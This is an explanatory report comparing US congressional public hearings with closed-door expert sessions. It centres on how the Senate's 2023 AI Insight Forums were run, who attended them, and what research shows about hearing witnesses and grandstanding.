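# Closed-door expert sessions and public hearings in making law for new technologies

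## What are closed-door expert sessions and public hearings?

Few legislators have technical training in the technologies they regulate, so they ask people who do. The US Congress does this mainly through public hearings and closed-door expert sessions. A public hearing is a formal committee session, open to the press and public, in which witnesses testify and answer questions on the record. In a closed-door expert session, legislators meet with invited experts without the press or public present, and usually no transcript is published. In autumn 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, while congressional committees continued to hold public hearings on AI.

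Americans have argued over legislative secrecy since the first Congresses. In 1793 members of the House of Representatives quarrelled over a rule that cleared the galleries when the President sent a confidential message, and the rule's supporters won. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Lawmaking* (2011) contrasts the views of two later politicians. Woodrow Wilson held that government must be "absolutely public in everything that affects it". Robert Luce, a congressman who wrote about legislatures, thought this impractical because compromise is possible behind closed doors but difficult before spectators. Both men were thinking mainly of bargaining over bills, and the argument for privacy may be stronger or weaker when legislators are learning from experts.

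### How a hearing works

Witnesses can testify at a Senate hearing only if the committee invites them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), and staff often interview candidates before the chair sends a formal letter. So the first stage of a public hearing takes place in private. A checklist from the Congressional Research Service (2026) advises staff to choose witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders". Committees generally want a range of views, but they are free to invite witnesses from one side only.

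Minority-party members of the committee may call their own witnesses on at least one day if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends. They seldom invoke this right formally, because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. The House has a similar rule, but there the committee (in practice its majority) is also "the sole judge of the pertinence of the testimony" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Committees can subpoena people who refuse to come, but most accept because testifying is a good way to publicise their views.

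Witnesses then submit written testimony, which can usually be as long as they like, and read a summary of it aloud at the hearing. Senate witnesses must file their statements at least a day ahead, except those appearing before the Appropriations Committee, and individual committees often want them 24 to 72 hours ahead.

The House also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose their interests. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out this "Truth-in-Testimony" rule. Witnesses must supply a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the matter. This leaves a sizeable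 gap in technology hearings, because an academic whose laboratory is funded by a grant from a technology company need not disclose the grant unless they hold such a position there. The Senate's rule on written statements requires no such disclosures.

A witness at a hearing on proposed legislation will probably not be under oath. Any senator may administer an oath, but most committees rarely require one except at investigative and confirmation hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) guide on testimony.

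After the opening statements, members ask questions, which staff often draft. Senators commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, but some committees use an "early bird" rule and go by order of arrival. The Senate has no chamber-wide time limit, but some committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Five minutes is the standard for every House committee, although a committee can vote to let selected members question for up to an hour, with equal time for each party. Five minutes is short for a technical subject, and one long answer can use up most of it. Members can partly make up for this with written questions after the hearing. Committees also often seat witnesses with opposing views on one panel, which some observers think stimulates debate and draws out more pertinent information.

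Senate committees must post a recording or transcript of each public hearing online within 21 business days and keep it there until the end of the following Congress. Most committees also print the hearing record, which can include full statements, answers to follow-up questions, and letters from people who did not appear. House transcripts must be substantially verbatim, and speakers may correct only grammatical, typing and technical errors.

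Committee members can draw on that record at the markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Senate rules encourage committees to make "every reasonable effort" to print the hearings on a bill before the full chamber debates it. Agencies that later write regulations under the law can consult the printed hearings for evidence of the problem Congress wanted to address. Judges who use legislative history to interpret an ambiguous statute can consult them too, though they tend to give a hearing less weight than a committee's own report because a witness does not speak for Congress. Testimony can also reach a court when prosecutors charge a witness with perjury. In *United States v. Reinecke* (1975), cited in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, an appeals court overturned a perjury conviction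 because a Senate committee had never published its rule on how many members must be present to take sworn testimony.

### When a committee may close its doors

Rule XXVI of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* makes all U.S. Senate committee and subcommittee meetings, including hearings, open by default. To close one, a member must make a motion and another must second it. The committee may then go into closed session only to discuss whether the subject qualifies for a closed meeting. It must immediately return to open session for a recorded vote, and a majority of its members must agree to the closure. One vote can cover a series of meetings on the same subject for up to fourteen days.

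The rule allows six grounds:

- secrets of national defence or confidential foreign relations;
- the committee's own staffing and internal management;
- matters that would accuse a person of a crime, disgrace them or clearly invade their privacy;
- the identity of informers, or details of a criminal investigation that must stay secret;
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information, under narrow conditions;
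- anything that another law or government regulation requires officials to keep confidential.

A technology company would most likely invoke the commercial ground for closing a hearing. This ground applies only if an Act of Congress requires the information to be kept confidential, or if the government obtained it in confidence and needs to keep it secret to prevent undue harm to the company's competitive position. Encouraging experts to be more candid is not a permitted ground, so a committee cannot lawfully close a hearing solely for that purpose.

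House Rule XI has fewer grounds for closing a hearing and stricter time limits. A committee may vote to close a hearing if holding it in public would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information or violate a law or House rule. A separate provision covers testimony that may defame, degrade or incriminate someone. The vote closes the hearing for that day. Most committees can add one more closed day, but four, including Armed Services and Intelligence, can add up to five.

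A Senate committee must keep a transcript or recording of a closed meeting unless a majority votes not to. In the House, nobody may release evidence from a closed session without the committee's authorisation. House members who are not on the committee may generally read the evidence, but only in the committee's rooms and without copying it or taking notes.

### What the sunshine reforms changed

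Congress wrote most of these rules in the 1970s as part of the open-government measures known as the sunshine reforms. The reforms mainly targeted markups, the sessions where committees draft legislation. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics who write for policymakers, committees had for two centuries often heard witnesses in public but usually drafted legislation in private. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Government in the Sunshine Act* (1975) report left the rules on hearings unchanged because the law already required committees to open them unless they had specified grounds for closing.

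In March 1973 the House adopted a rule favouring open committee meetings. Until then, all but one of its committees had marked up bills in private. In the rule's first year 80 percent of markups were open, rising to 88 percent in 1974. In 1975 the House limited how long a committee could stay closed, and in 1977 it required a majority of members to be present for the vote to close. The Senate followed on 5 November 1975. According to Vaden's *Government in the Sunshine* (1975), it rejected its Rules Committee's proposal to let each committee choose its own policy and adopted a general rule of openness instead. That year both chambers also opened their conference committees, which reconcile House and Senate versions of a bill and had met in secret, with a handful of exceptions, since 1789.

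The reforms had a large and lasting effect on formal meetings. By 2007, the Congressional Research Service (2007) described the "vast majority" of Senate hearings as open. The effect on deliberation is harder to judge. The Senate's Banking and Interior committees, which had opened their markups in 1973, found that openness had neither interfered with their work nor inhibited discussion, but they were early adopters assessing their own experiment. Some discussion moved to meetings the rules did not cover. One senator later recalled that agreement in conferences became harder to reach once they were open, so members "would break up into smaller groups" and meet privately. Committees still hold pre-hearing and pre-markup sessions that the public cannot watch. Some political scientists also argue that the reforms strengthened lobbyists.

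### Forums and advisory groups

Senate Rule XXVI governs committees and their subcommittees, so it does not cover a forum that party leaders invite senators to attend. Such a forum cannot issue subpoenas, amend bills or send them to the Senate floor. Unlike a committee, it does not have to give a week's public notice, hear witnesses for the minority, hold a recorded vote before closing its doors or provide a transcript within 21 business days. The hosts of the AI Insight Forums could therefore exclude the public without a vote.

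Meeting privately is not irregular. Party caucuses, policy committees and leadership strategy sessions all do so, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A forum can also be public. The transcription company Rev's *Congressional Testimony Transcripts* page includes a public forum at which congressional Democrats took testimony from an immigration-enforcement whistleblower. Such an event may resemble a hearing, but it is still a forum if no committee convenes it.

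If a president had gathered the same experts, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 might have applied. It covers groups that the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), a covered group must file a charter, balance the points of view among its members, announce its meetings, hold them in public unless it has grounds to close them, and let the public inspect its records. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Congress passed the Act partly out of concern that outsiders could sway federal decisions without public scrutiny.

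The Act does not cover Congress, because it takes its definition of "agency" from another section of the U.S. Code that expressly excludes "the Congress". Senators can therefore invite a lopsided group of advisers, meet them in private and keep no minutes without breaking this law.

The Act's regulations narrow this contrast, however, by exempting groups that meet to give individual advice or exchange facts. A cabinet secretary who invites twenty executives to give their separate opinions, without asking for a joint recommendation, can probably hold that meeting in private too.

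### Between open and closed

Several common formats fall between the televised hearing and the private conversation. In a classified briefing, officials present classified material to members and to staff with security clearance. House members must swear an oath of secrecy before they see classified information, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees treat any they receive as closed-session evidence. Staff briefings are less formal and much more common. In these, an expert, company or campaign group explains something to the aides who draft questions and bills, and no chamber rule requires a transcript. In a roundtable, invited participants hold a discussion without formal testimony. It may be open or closed, and a committee can hold one instead of calling the usual panel of witnesses.

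Some meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the international affairs institute in London that devised it. Chatham House explains that participants may use whatever they learn but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. The Rule is therefore narrower than the secrecy people often take it to mean. When it is not strict enough, the institute holds some events "off the record". Publishing a guest list while keeping the discussion private is nearly the opposite of following the Rule.

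The terms "open" and "closed" cover five choices that a convener can make separately: whom to invite, who may ask questions, whether to keep a record, whether to attach names to remarks, and when to publish anything. The table gives the usual choices, but individual meetings vary, especially in the lower rows.

| Format | Who is invited | Who may ask questions | Record | Names attached to remarks | Publication |
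|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Committee's choice, with minority rights | Committee members in turn, sometimes staff | Transcript or recording | Yes | Live, then a posted record |
| Closed committee hearing | Committee's choice, with minority rights | Committee members in turn, sometimes staff | Yes, though a Senate committee can vote to forgo it | Yes, inside the record | In the House, only if the committee authorises it |
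| Classified briefing | Officials, members, cleared staff | Members | Varies | Inside the room | Normally none |
| Staff briefing | Staff's choice | Staff | Private notes | No fixed rule | None |
| Roundtable | Convener's choice | Often all participants | Convener's choice | Convener's choice | Convener's choice |
| Chatham House Rule meeting | Organiser's choice | Usually all participants | Organiser's choice | Not outside the room | Content at any time, without names |
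| Party leaders' forum | Leaders' choice | Leaders' choice | Leaders' choice | Leaders' choice | Leaders' choice |

These choices do not always go together. A closed committee hearing can leave a fuller record than an open roundtable, although historians may wait up to fifty years to read it. Participants in a meeting under the Chatham House Rule can report what was said the same afternoon, but never who said it. The formats differ least in how people are invited, because someone always draws up the list in private. In a public hearing, however, the minority party has a formal claim to some of the witness places, and anyone can later see who filled them.

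## How were the Senate's 2023 AI forums run, and who was in the room?

On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that committee hearings alone would not prepare Congress to legislate on AI. In the transcript (CSIS, 2023), he objects mainly to the format. He said members make opening statements, then ask about different issues for five minutes each, and by the time Congress acts "AI will have evolved into something new". He wanted developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers to debate around one table until they found some common ground. Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

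Schumer's argument about speed was weak, because the Senate had already held about a dozen hearings on AI by mid-September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). His objection to the five-minute turns was stronger. But neither is a reason to keep the public out, and he gave no such reason that day. He said "We intend to be an open process", apparently meaning that many groups would get to speak. At an IBM event in July, he added that senators and their staff would "just listen". VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door* pointed out that he had still not mentioned excluding the press and public.

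Schumer, a New York Democrat, chose three co-hosts: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They had already run three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wrote to Schumer in June to object that Congress should do this work in the open.

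Schumer listed ten subjects in his June speech. The hosts turned them into nine forums, held on six days between 13 September and 6 December. They combined copyright with transparency and gave elections a separate session.

### The session of 13 September

The first forum lasted most of a day and was held in the Kennedy Caucus Room, in a Senate office building. The 22 invited guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates. Three union presidents and several civil-rights and technology campaigners also attended. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, was the only academic.

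Each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). Speakers probably went over their time, since 22 three-minute speeches would take little more than an hour, and Raw Story reported that Senator John Hickenlooper left after more than two hours of opening speeches.

Reporters pieced together the discussion from attendees' accounts. Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risk. Zuckerberg brought up the choice between closed and open-source models. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licensing schemes that some other companies favoured. Raji told Jalonick and O'Brien that she had tried to draw attention to harms AI was already causing.

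The hosts gave the most emphasis to a show of hands. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer told reporters that every person raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Jalonick and O'Brien say the question was about a government role in overseeing AI. The Senate AI roadmap, the policy document the hosts published in May 2024, reports that everyone agreed government should foster innovation "while establishing appropriate guardrails". An executive who wanted research subsidies and no licences could have raised a hand for the roadmap's version.

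The exact wording matters because the hosts later used the vote. Schumer opened the second forum by reminding a new set of guests of it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended, thought the vote settled whether to regulate and left only "what" and "how" to decide.

### Senators without a microphone

The schedule described the forums as "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). At the first forum, the hosts moderated while the other senators sat in the audience. They could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*.

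Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, attended and came out angry. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," she told Raw Story. She objected that technology billionaires could lobby unchallenged for rules that protected their near-monopolies, and that senators learned nothing about one another's views, which they would need to know to reach a compromise.

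Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him comparing the event to "a giant cocktail party" for the industry. He wanted the executives to testify under oath at a hearing or, failing that, an open meeting. They would probably not have been under oath at a hearing, but he would have had a turn to question them. John Thune, the second-ranking Senate Republican, also complained that senators had no chance to be heard and called the format inefficient.

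Rounds, one of the hosts, replied that closing the doors would prevent "grandstanding" and let lawmakers feel comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. The claim about grandstanding is plausible. The claim about questions fits badly with a rule that kept most lawmakers from asking anything aloud, so at the first forum only the hosts could benefit. Young, another host, challenged the critics to name experts missing from the list. Rounds added that the guests competed with one another and held different views.

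Some of the industry's usual critics did not object to the forums. Bernie Sanders thought an exchange of ideas was fine. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired a public AI hearing with Hawley the day before, said that nobody had to attend and that bills would still go through committee.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, guessed that the ban on questions might have been a courtesy to the guests, "so that they would not get challenged". She had missed all three summer briefings and expected little from the forum. Even without asking questions, she left with a notebook full of notes, having heard for the first time about AI audits and about algorithms that reinforce discrimination. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sat through the same forum and said he had heard little about how to regulate.

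### Counting the guests

An appendix to the Senate AI roadmap lists 174 names. Thirty-one are for the first forum, which had 22 invited guests and a second person from nine of the invited organisations. Leaving out those nine gives 165 places, the same total as in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023).

The table sorts those 165 by the affiliation printed in the appendix. Industry includes companies, investors, consultancies, law firms and trade associations. Civil society includes advocacy groups, think tanks, professional bodies and nonprofit laboratories. "Other" includes serving and retired public officials and their associations. The table classifies people listed under a former post by that post.

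| Forum | Date (2023) | Guests | Industry | Civil society | Academia | Unions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 13 September | 22 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Innovation | 24 October | 21 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Workforce | 1 November | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 1 November | 16 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Elections and democracy | 8 November | 18 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
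| 6. Privacy and liability | 8 November | 16 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 29 November | 19 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8. AI risks | 6 December | 17 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. National security | 6 December | 21 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 165 | 71 | 52 | 20 | 16 | 6 |

Industry therefore had 43 percent of the places, civil society 32 percent, academia 12 percent and unions 10 percent. Some classifications are debatable. The appendix lists Schmidt as chair of a think tank, for example, and counting him with industry would raise its share by about a point. The totals agree closely with an independent tally by the journalist Gabby Miller, who followed the whole series for Tech Policy Press. After six forums and 108 guests, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) listed 44 from industry and 14 from academia, compared with 43 and 15 in this report's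 count.

Industry was the largest group but held a majority at only three forums. One of these was the first, which drew by far the most senators and press. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, put the combined wealth of the people in that room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the wider public. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth forum, was unhappy with the balance of the first but thought later ones were more diverse. After two forums, the writer and director Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 guests had been an artist. Venkatasubramanian said that the lack of a forum on civil rights "continues to be a problem".

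The guest list is only a rough measure of influence, because some guests talked much more than others. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who ran the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Ton-That described how Ukraine used the software to identify Russian soldiers, and a labour leader replied that facial recognition had also been used to surveil workers and unmask protesters. Miller attributes Ton-That's airtime partly to the format, which let people speak more freely than at a hearing. At a hearing, a chair enforcing time limits would probably have cut him short.

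Four people attended two forums each: Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation. Schmidt, Karp, and Fanning returned for the session on national security.

### Who came to listen

Senators' attendance fell steeply. Miller counted more than 65 at the first forum, about two-thirds of the chamber. Around 20, including the hosts, came to at least part of the second, according to VentureBeat. On 8 November, 11 senators besides the hosts attended at least part of one or both of the day's sessions. Five did so on 29 November. On 6 December, two came to the forum on AI risks and five to the one on national security. Most of these figures include anyone who stayed for even part of a session, so they overstate how many senators were present at any one time.

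Congressional staff kept attending the forums. Guests estimated that about 60 were at the second, and Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso, saw around 80 taking notes at the seventh. Staff write much of the legislation, so Congress may have learned more from the forums than the senators' attendance suggests. But if staff were the main audience, the hosts could have achieved much the same with ordinary staff briefings, which attract far less attention.

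### The eighth forum: putting a number on catastrophe

The later forums were shorter and followed a tighter plan. At the eighth, on the morning of 6 December, 17 guests met to discuss long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". They included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum*, set aside an hour for risks, to be led by him and Young, and an hour for solutions, to be led by Rounds and Heinrich. He also asked the guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity or nuclear power.

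Schumer asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He then asked each participant to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart.

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, gave a figure in double digits. He told Miller that the exact number wasn't useful to him because anything in that range was unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, declined to give a number and compared the risk to other hypothetical ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question on the grounds that the outcome depends on what people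 decide, while a forecast treats it like the weather.

Several guests answered zero. Russell said these answers "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter", meaning people who worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was a little surprised that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

This is one participant's recollection, and Russell had taken a public position by signing the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The pattern he describes could arise even if everyone answered honestly, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. Still, by his account, the guests' stated views matched their interests even in a closed session. The hosts' published summary of the forum reports that participants "varied substantially" in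 their concern but does not mention the round of estimates or give anyone's figure.

The rest of the discussion was less stark. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, said that many guests wanted to deal with present harms such as discrimination and disinformation, partly because these could grow into larger ones. Some people suspect AI companies of regulatory capture, talking up catastrophe to obtain rules that would keep competitors out, but attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed this idea. Russell wanted more time on solutions. He said that nobody had claimed to know how to keep such systems under control, yet many people were saying there was no risk.

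### The ninth forum: national security

That afternoon 21 guests discussed military and intelligence uses of AI. Ten came from companies or a trade association, among them Palantir, Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. The session was less evenly split than the table suggests, because only two of the seven guests listed as civil society came from civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice. Most of the others came from think tanks concerned with defence and technology. One of them, Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, had also co-founded the consultancy WestExec Advisors. Matthew Biggs of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers was the only union representative. Miller judged the forum "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine.

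Schumer framed the discussion around competition with China, which he mentioned eight times in about 450 words. He put the first questions to Schmidt, who called for more government money to develop AI for defence, as did most of the technology companies. According to Flournoy, the companies also wanted reforms that would make the Pentagon a better customer. When several guests urged the government to "make big bets on AI", Biggs objected that the billions of dollars involved were taxpayers' money and needed strict oversight. The ACLU warned in its written statement against a system with firm safeguards for most agencies but sweeping exemptions for national security. According to Miller, guests barely discussed whether the government should spend more on military AI or the dangers of doing so.

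The hosts wrote in their summary that participants "agreed" on the need for robust investment and for the Defense Department to have sufficient access to AI. The summary leaves out all dissent, including Biggs's objection and the civil-liberties groups' concerns.

### What reached the public

The hosts published the guest lists, some of their own opening remarks and the guests' written statements, but no transcript. The appendix to the Senate AI roadmap links to statements from 142 of the 143 guests at the second to ninth forums, but to none from the first, which had the most famous guests. It also has a paragraph on each forum, which reports what "participants" or "some participants" thought without naming them.

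The written statements are a better record than the phrase "closed-door" suggests, and researchers can use them to compare what companies, unions and academics asked for. But they contain only prepared positions. The hosts justified the format by the "unvarnished" exchanges it would produce, and the public has to rely on people who were there for accounts of those. Miller's tracker draws on interviews with guests from almost every session, some of whom described other people's remarks as well as their own. Guests could not count on confidentiality, which probably limited how frank anyone was.

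### What participants made of the privacy

Before the first forum, Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that the closed format was a tradeoff because people can be more direct when they do not have to stick to public talking points, but there is "no accountability for what's said". After attending the second forum, he described the mood as positive but wished the group had spent more time on specific regulatory frameworks. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, also found that session robust and encouraging. She said the important part would come when senators started drafting.

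Guests had mixed views on whether two or three hours were enough. The fourth forum allotted two hours to 16 people, an average of seven and a half minutes each, less any time the senators spoke. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in lending but did not have time to raise her hand again. Meeting in private does not give speakers more time, and a hearing with four or five witnesses gives each of them longer.

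Capps made the strongest case for closing the doors. He told Lazzaro that the senators at the seventh forum asked strong, well-informed questions and that nobody was after a partisan moment for television. He saw the panelists disagree with one another but noticed no contention between the senators. The lack of cameras may explain this, but so may the small number of senators present. By 29 November only five besides the hosts were dropping in, probably those who already cared about the subject.

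## What do legislators learn from public hearings?

Nobody has directly measured how much members of Congress learn from a hearing. But researchers can use transcripts to study which witnesses committees call, how those witnesses talk and how members use their speaking time.

### Who testifies

The largest collection of evidence is in Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), which covers 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by affiliation. Federal officials made up 25 percent of witnesses, and state and local officials another 11 percent. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17 percent, and universities and think tanks 8 percent. Labour unions and ordinary citizens each made up between 2 and 3 percent.

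The House called 29,665 witnesses in 1977 and 1978. The number of people testifying in Congress has since fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, although the data for the latest years are incomplete.

The researchers used House hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to measure how much "analytical" information each witness gave, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong, rather than anecdotes and personal experience. There was too much testimony to read by hand, so they counted keywords. Their list combined words for thinking and reasoning from a standard dictionary, words that members often use when asking for information, and similar word stems. A witness's score is the share of these keywords in their testimony. The researchers then compared the scores of different types of witnesses, adjusting for the committee, the issue and the Congress.

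Federal officials and people from think tanks and universities scored highest, while unaffiliated citizens and religious representatives scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was modest, at 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The measure is also crude, since a lobbyist who quotes statistics selectively can use the same vocabulary as an economist who quotes them fairly.

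Chairs choose witnesses according to what they want from a hearing. House committees called relatively more federal officials, researchers and companies to hearings with no bill attached. For hearings on a bill, they called more witnesses in total and a wider mix, with larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues infer that committees learn about a subject first and test the politics of a bill later. If so, the people a law would affect tend to testify after its drafters have formed their views.

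Party interest also shapes the witness list. When the House majority and the president came from different parties, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two. The drop in officials occurred mainly in the president's priority subjects. So committees called fewer of the best-informed witnesses when those witnesses worked for a president of the other party.

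House committees that had relied on the Office of Technology Assessment called fewer outside scientists to testify after it closed. The office advised Congress on emerging technologies from 1972 until the House's new Republican majority eliminated it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had requested the most reports from the office, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, with committees that had made little use of it. Researchers had made up 7.3 percent of witnesses on average, and their share at the two committees' hearings fell by at least 24 percent relative to the other committees.

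The likely reason is that finding and vetting experts takes knowledgeable staff. But the estimate rests on only two committees, and the House cut committee staff at the same time, so the loss of the office may not explain the whole drop. Congress had been without its in-house technology adviser for nearly three decades when Schumer sought outside advisers.

### Measuring grandstanding

Senator Rounds defended the closed forums as a way to prevent grandstanding, the use of a hearing to send a political message instead of to gather information. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park measured how intensely members grandstand, using about a million statements that House members made in 12,820 hearings between 1997 and 2016.

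Park began by hiring online workers to compare 3,000 paragraphs in pairs and pick the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. Park defined grandstanding as praising or denouncing a person or institution, taking a position on subjective grounds, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. Of 387 applicants, 169 passed the qualifying test. Each paragraph appeared in 20 comparisons, for a total of 30,000.

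A statistical model then turned the choices into scores. If paragraph *i* has score *a_i* and paragraph *j* has score *a_j*, the probability that worker *k* picks *j* is

exp(*b_k*(*a_j* − *a_i*)) / (1 + exp(*b_k*(*a_j* − *a_i*))),

where *b_k* stands for the worker's reliability. A paragraph that beats many others, in the eyes of reliable workers, ends up with a high score. Park trained machine-learning models on 2,700 of the paragraphs and tested the combined model on the other 300, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the human-based scores. The model then scored every statement on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 53.5 and a standard deviation of 15.2.

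The workers only compared paragraphs with one another, so the score ranks statements from more to less grandstanding but cannot show what share of hearing time is spent on it. It therefore can't be used to test the common complaint that hearings are mostly theatre.

Members grandstanded most when they had little power to make law. The same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when different parties held the House and the presidency, and 1.3 points higher when one party held both. Committee chairs' statements scored more than four points below those of other members. Members also grandstanded more in hearings where more of their colleagues spoke, and Park treats the number of speakers as a sign of public attention.

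Voters seem to reward grandstanding slightly. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, compared each member's average grandstanding score in a two-year term with the same member's vote share at the next election. Each extra point was associated with a vote share 0.07 percentage points higher. Most members' averages changed by 4.3 points or less from one term to the next, which would be worth at most about 0.3 percentage points. Political action committees, which pass on organised donors' money, did not reward grandstanding but gave more to members who got bills through. Park worries that this encourages members to make speeches for voters while passing legislation for donors.

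These results are correlational, as Park acknowledges, and later work casts some doubt on the electoral reward. *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, a 2026 study of politicians' personal attacks, found that attacks were associated with more media coverage but only modestly with vote share, and the link to vote share was not consistent across its tests. The two studies measure different behaviour, since a member can grandstand without insulting anybody. In both, however, the incentive depends on having an audience, which supports Rounds's argument for closed doors.

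Closing technology hearings to the public may be a stronger remedy for grandstanding than they need. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found that science and technology hearings had the lowest average grandstanding scores of any subject. Hearings about a problem scored about 0.65 points higher than hearings about a proposed solution, and about 1.4 points higher than hearings on how an existing policy was working. The differences are small, but a chair can act on them by holding a public hearing on a draft bill rather than on the problem alone.

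Their data end in 2016, and technology has become more partisan since. In January 2024, at a Senate hearing on children's safety online, Lindsey Graham told Mark Zuckerberg he had "blood on [his] hands", and headlines focused on moments like that one. Lewallen and colleagues think the hearing may have been atypical but also suggest the politics of technology may be changing.

### The Judiciary Committee's AI hearings

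A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach (2026) studied all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, listing the witnesses by affiliation and then grouping passages of one to six lines into recurring themes.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts industry at ten of sixteen. The study's own appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight labeled as technology industry only, three as partly industry and two as formerly industry. Industry's share is therefore 38 percent if only the first group is counted and 62 percent if all three are.

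To allow comparison with the closed forums, the table sorts the 21 witnesses by the affiliation under which they appeared, the same rule used for the forums' guests. It counts media companies and their trade associations as industry. The first column uses the broader categories of Ban and colleagues, so the match is approximate.

| Share of witnesses or guests | All committee hearings, 1960–2018 | Six Judiciary hearings on AI, 2023–24 | Nine AI Insight Forums, 2023 |
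|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17% | 62% (13 of 21) | 43% (71 of 165) |
| Labour unions | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Federal, state and local officials | 36% | 5% (1 of 21) | 4% at most |

Industry's share of the hearing seats includes William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who appeared at a session on insiders' perspectives. Without them, the share is still 52 percent. So holding sessions in public did not by itself broaden participation, at least in this subcommittee, where the hearings gave industry a larger share of the seats than the private forums did and gave unions none.

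Almost no officials took part in either the closed-door sessions or the hearings. The only one at the hearings was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who spoke about election deepfakes. Federal officials, usually the largest group of witnesses, were probably missing because no federal agency was in charge of AI.

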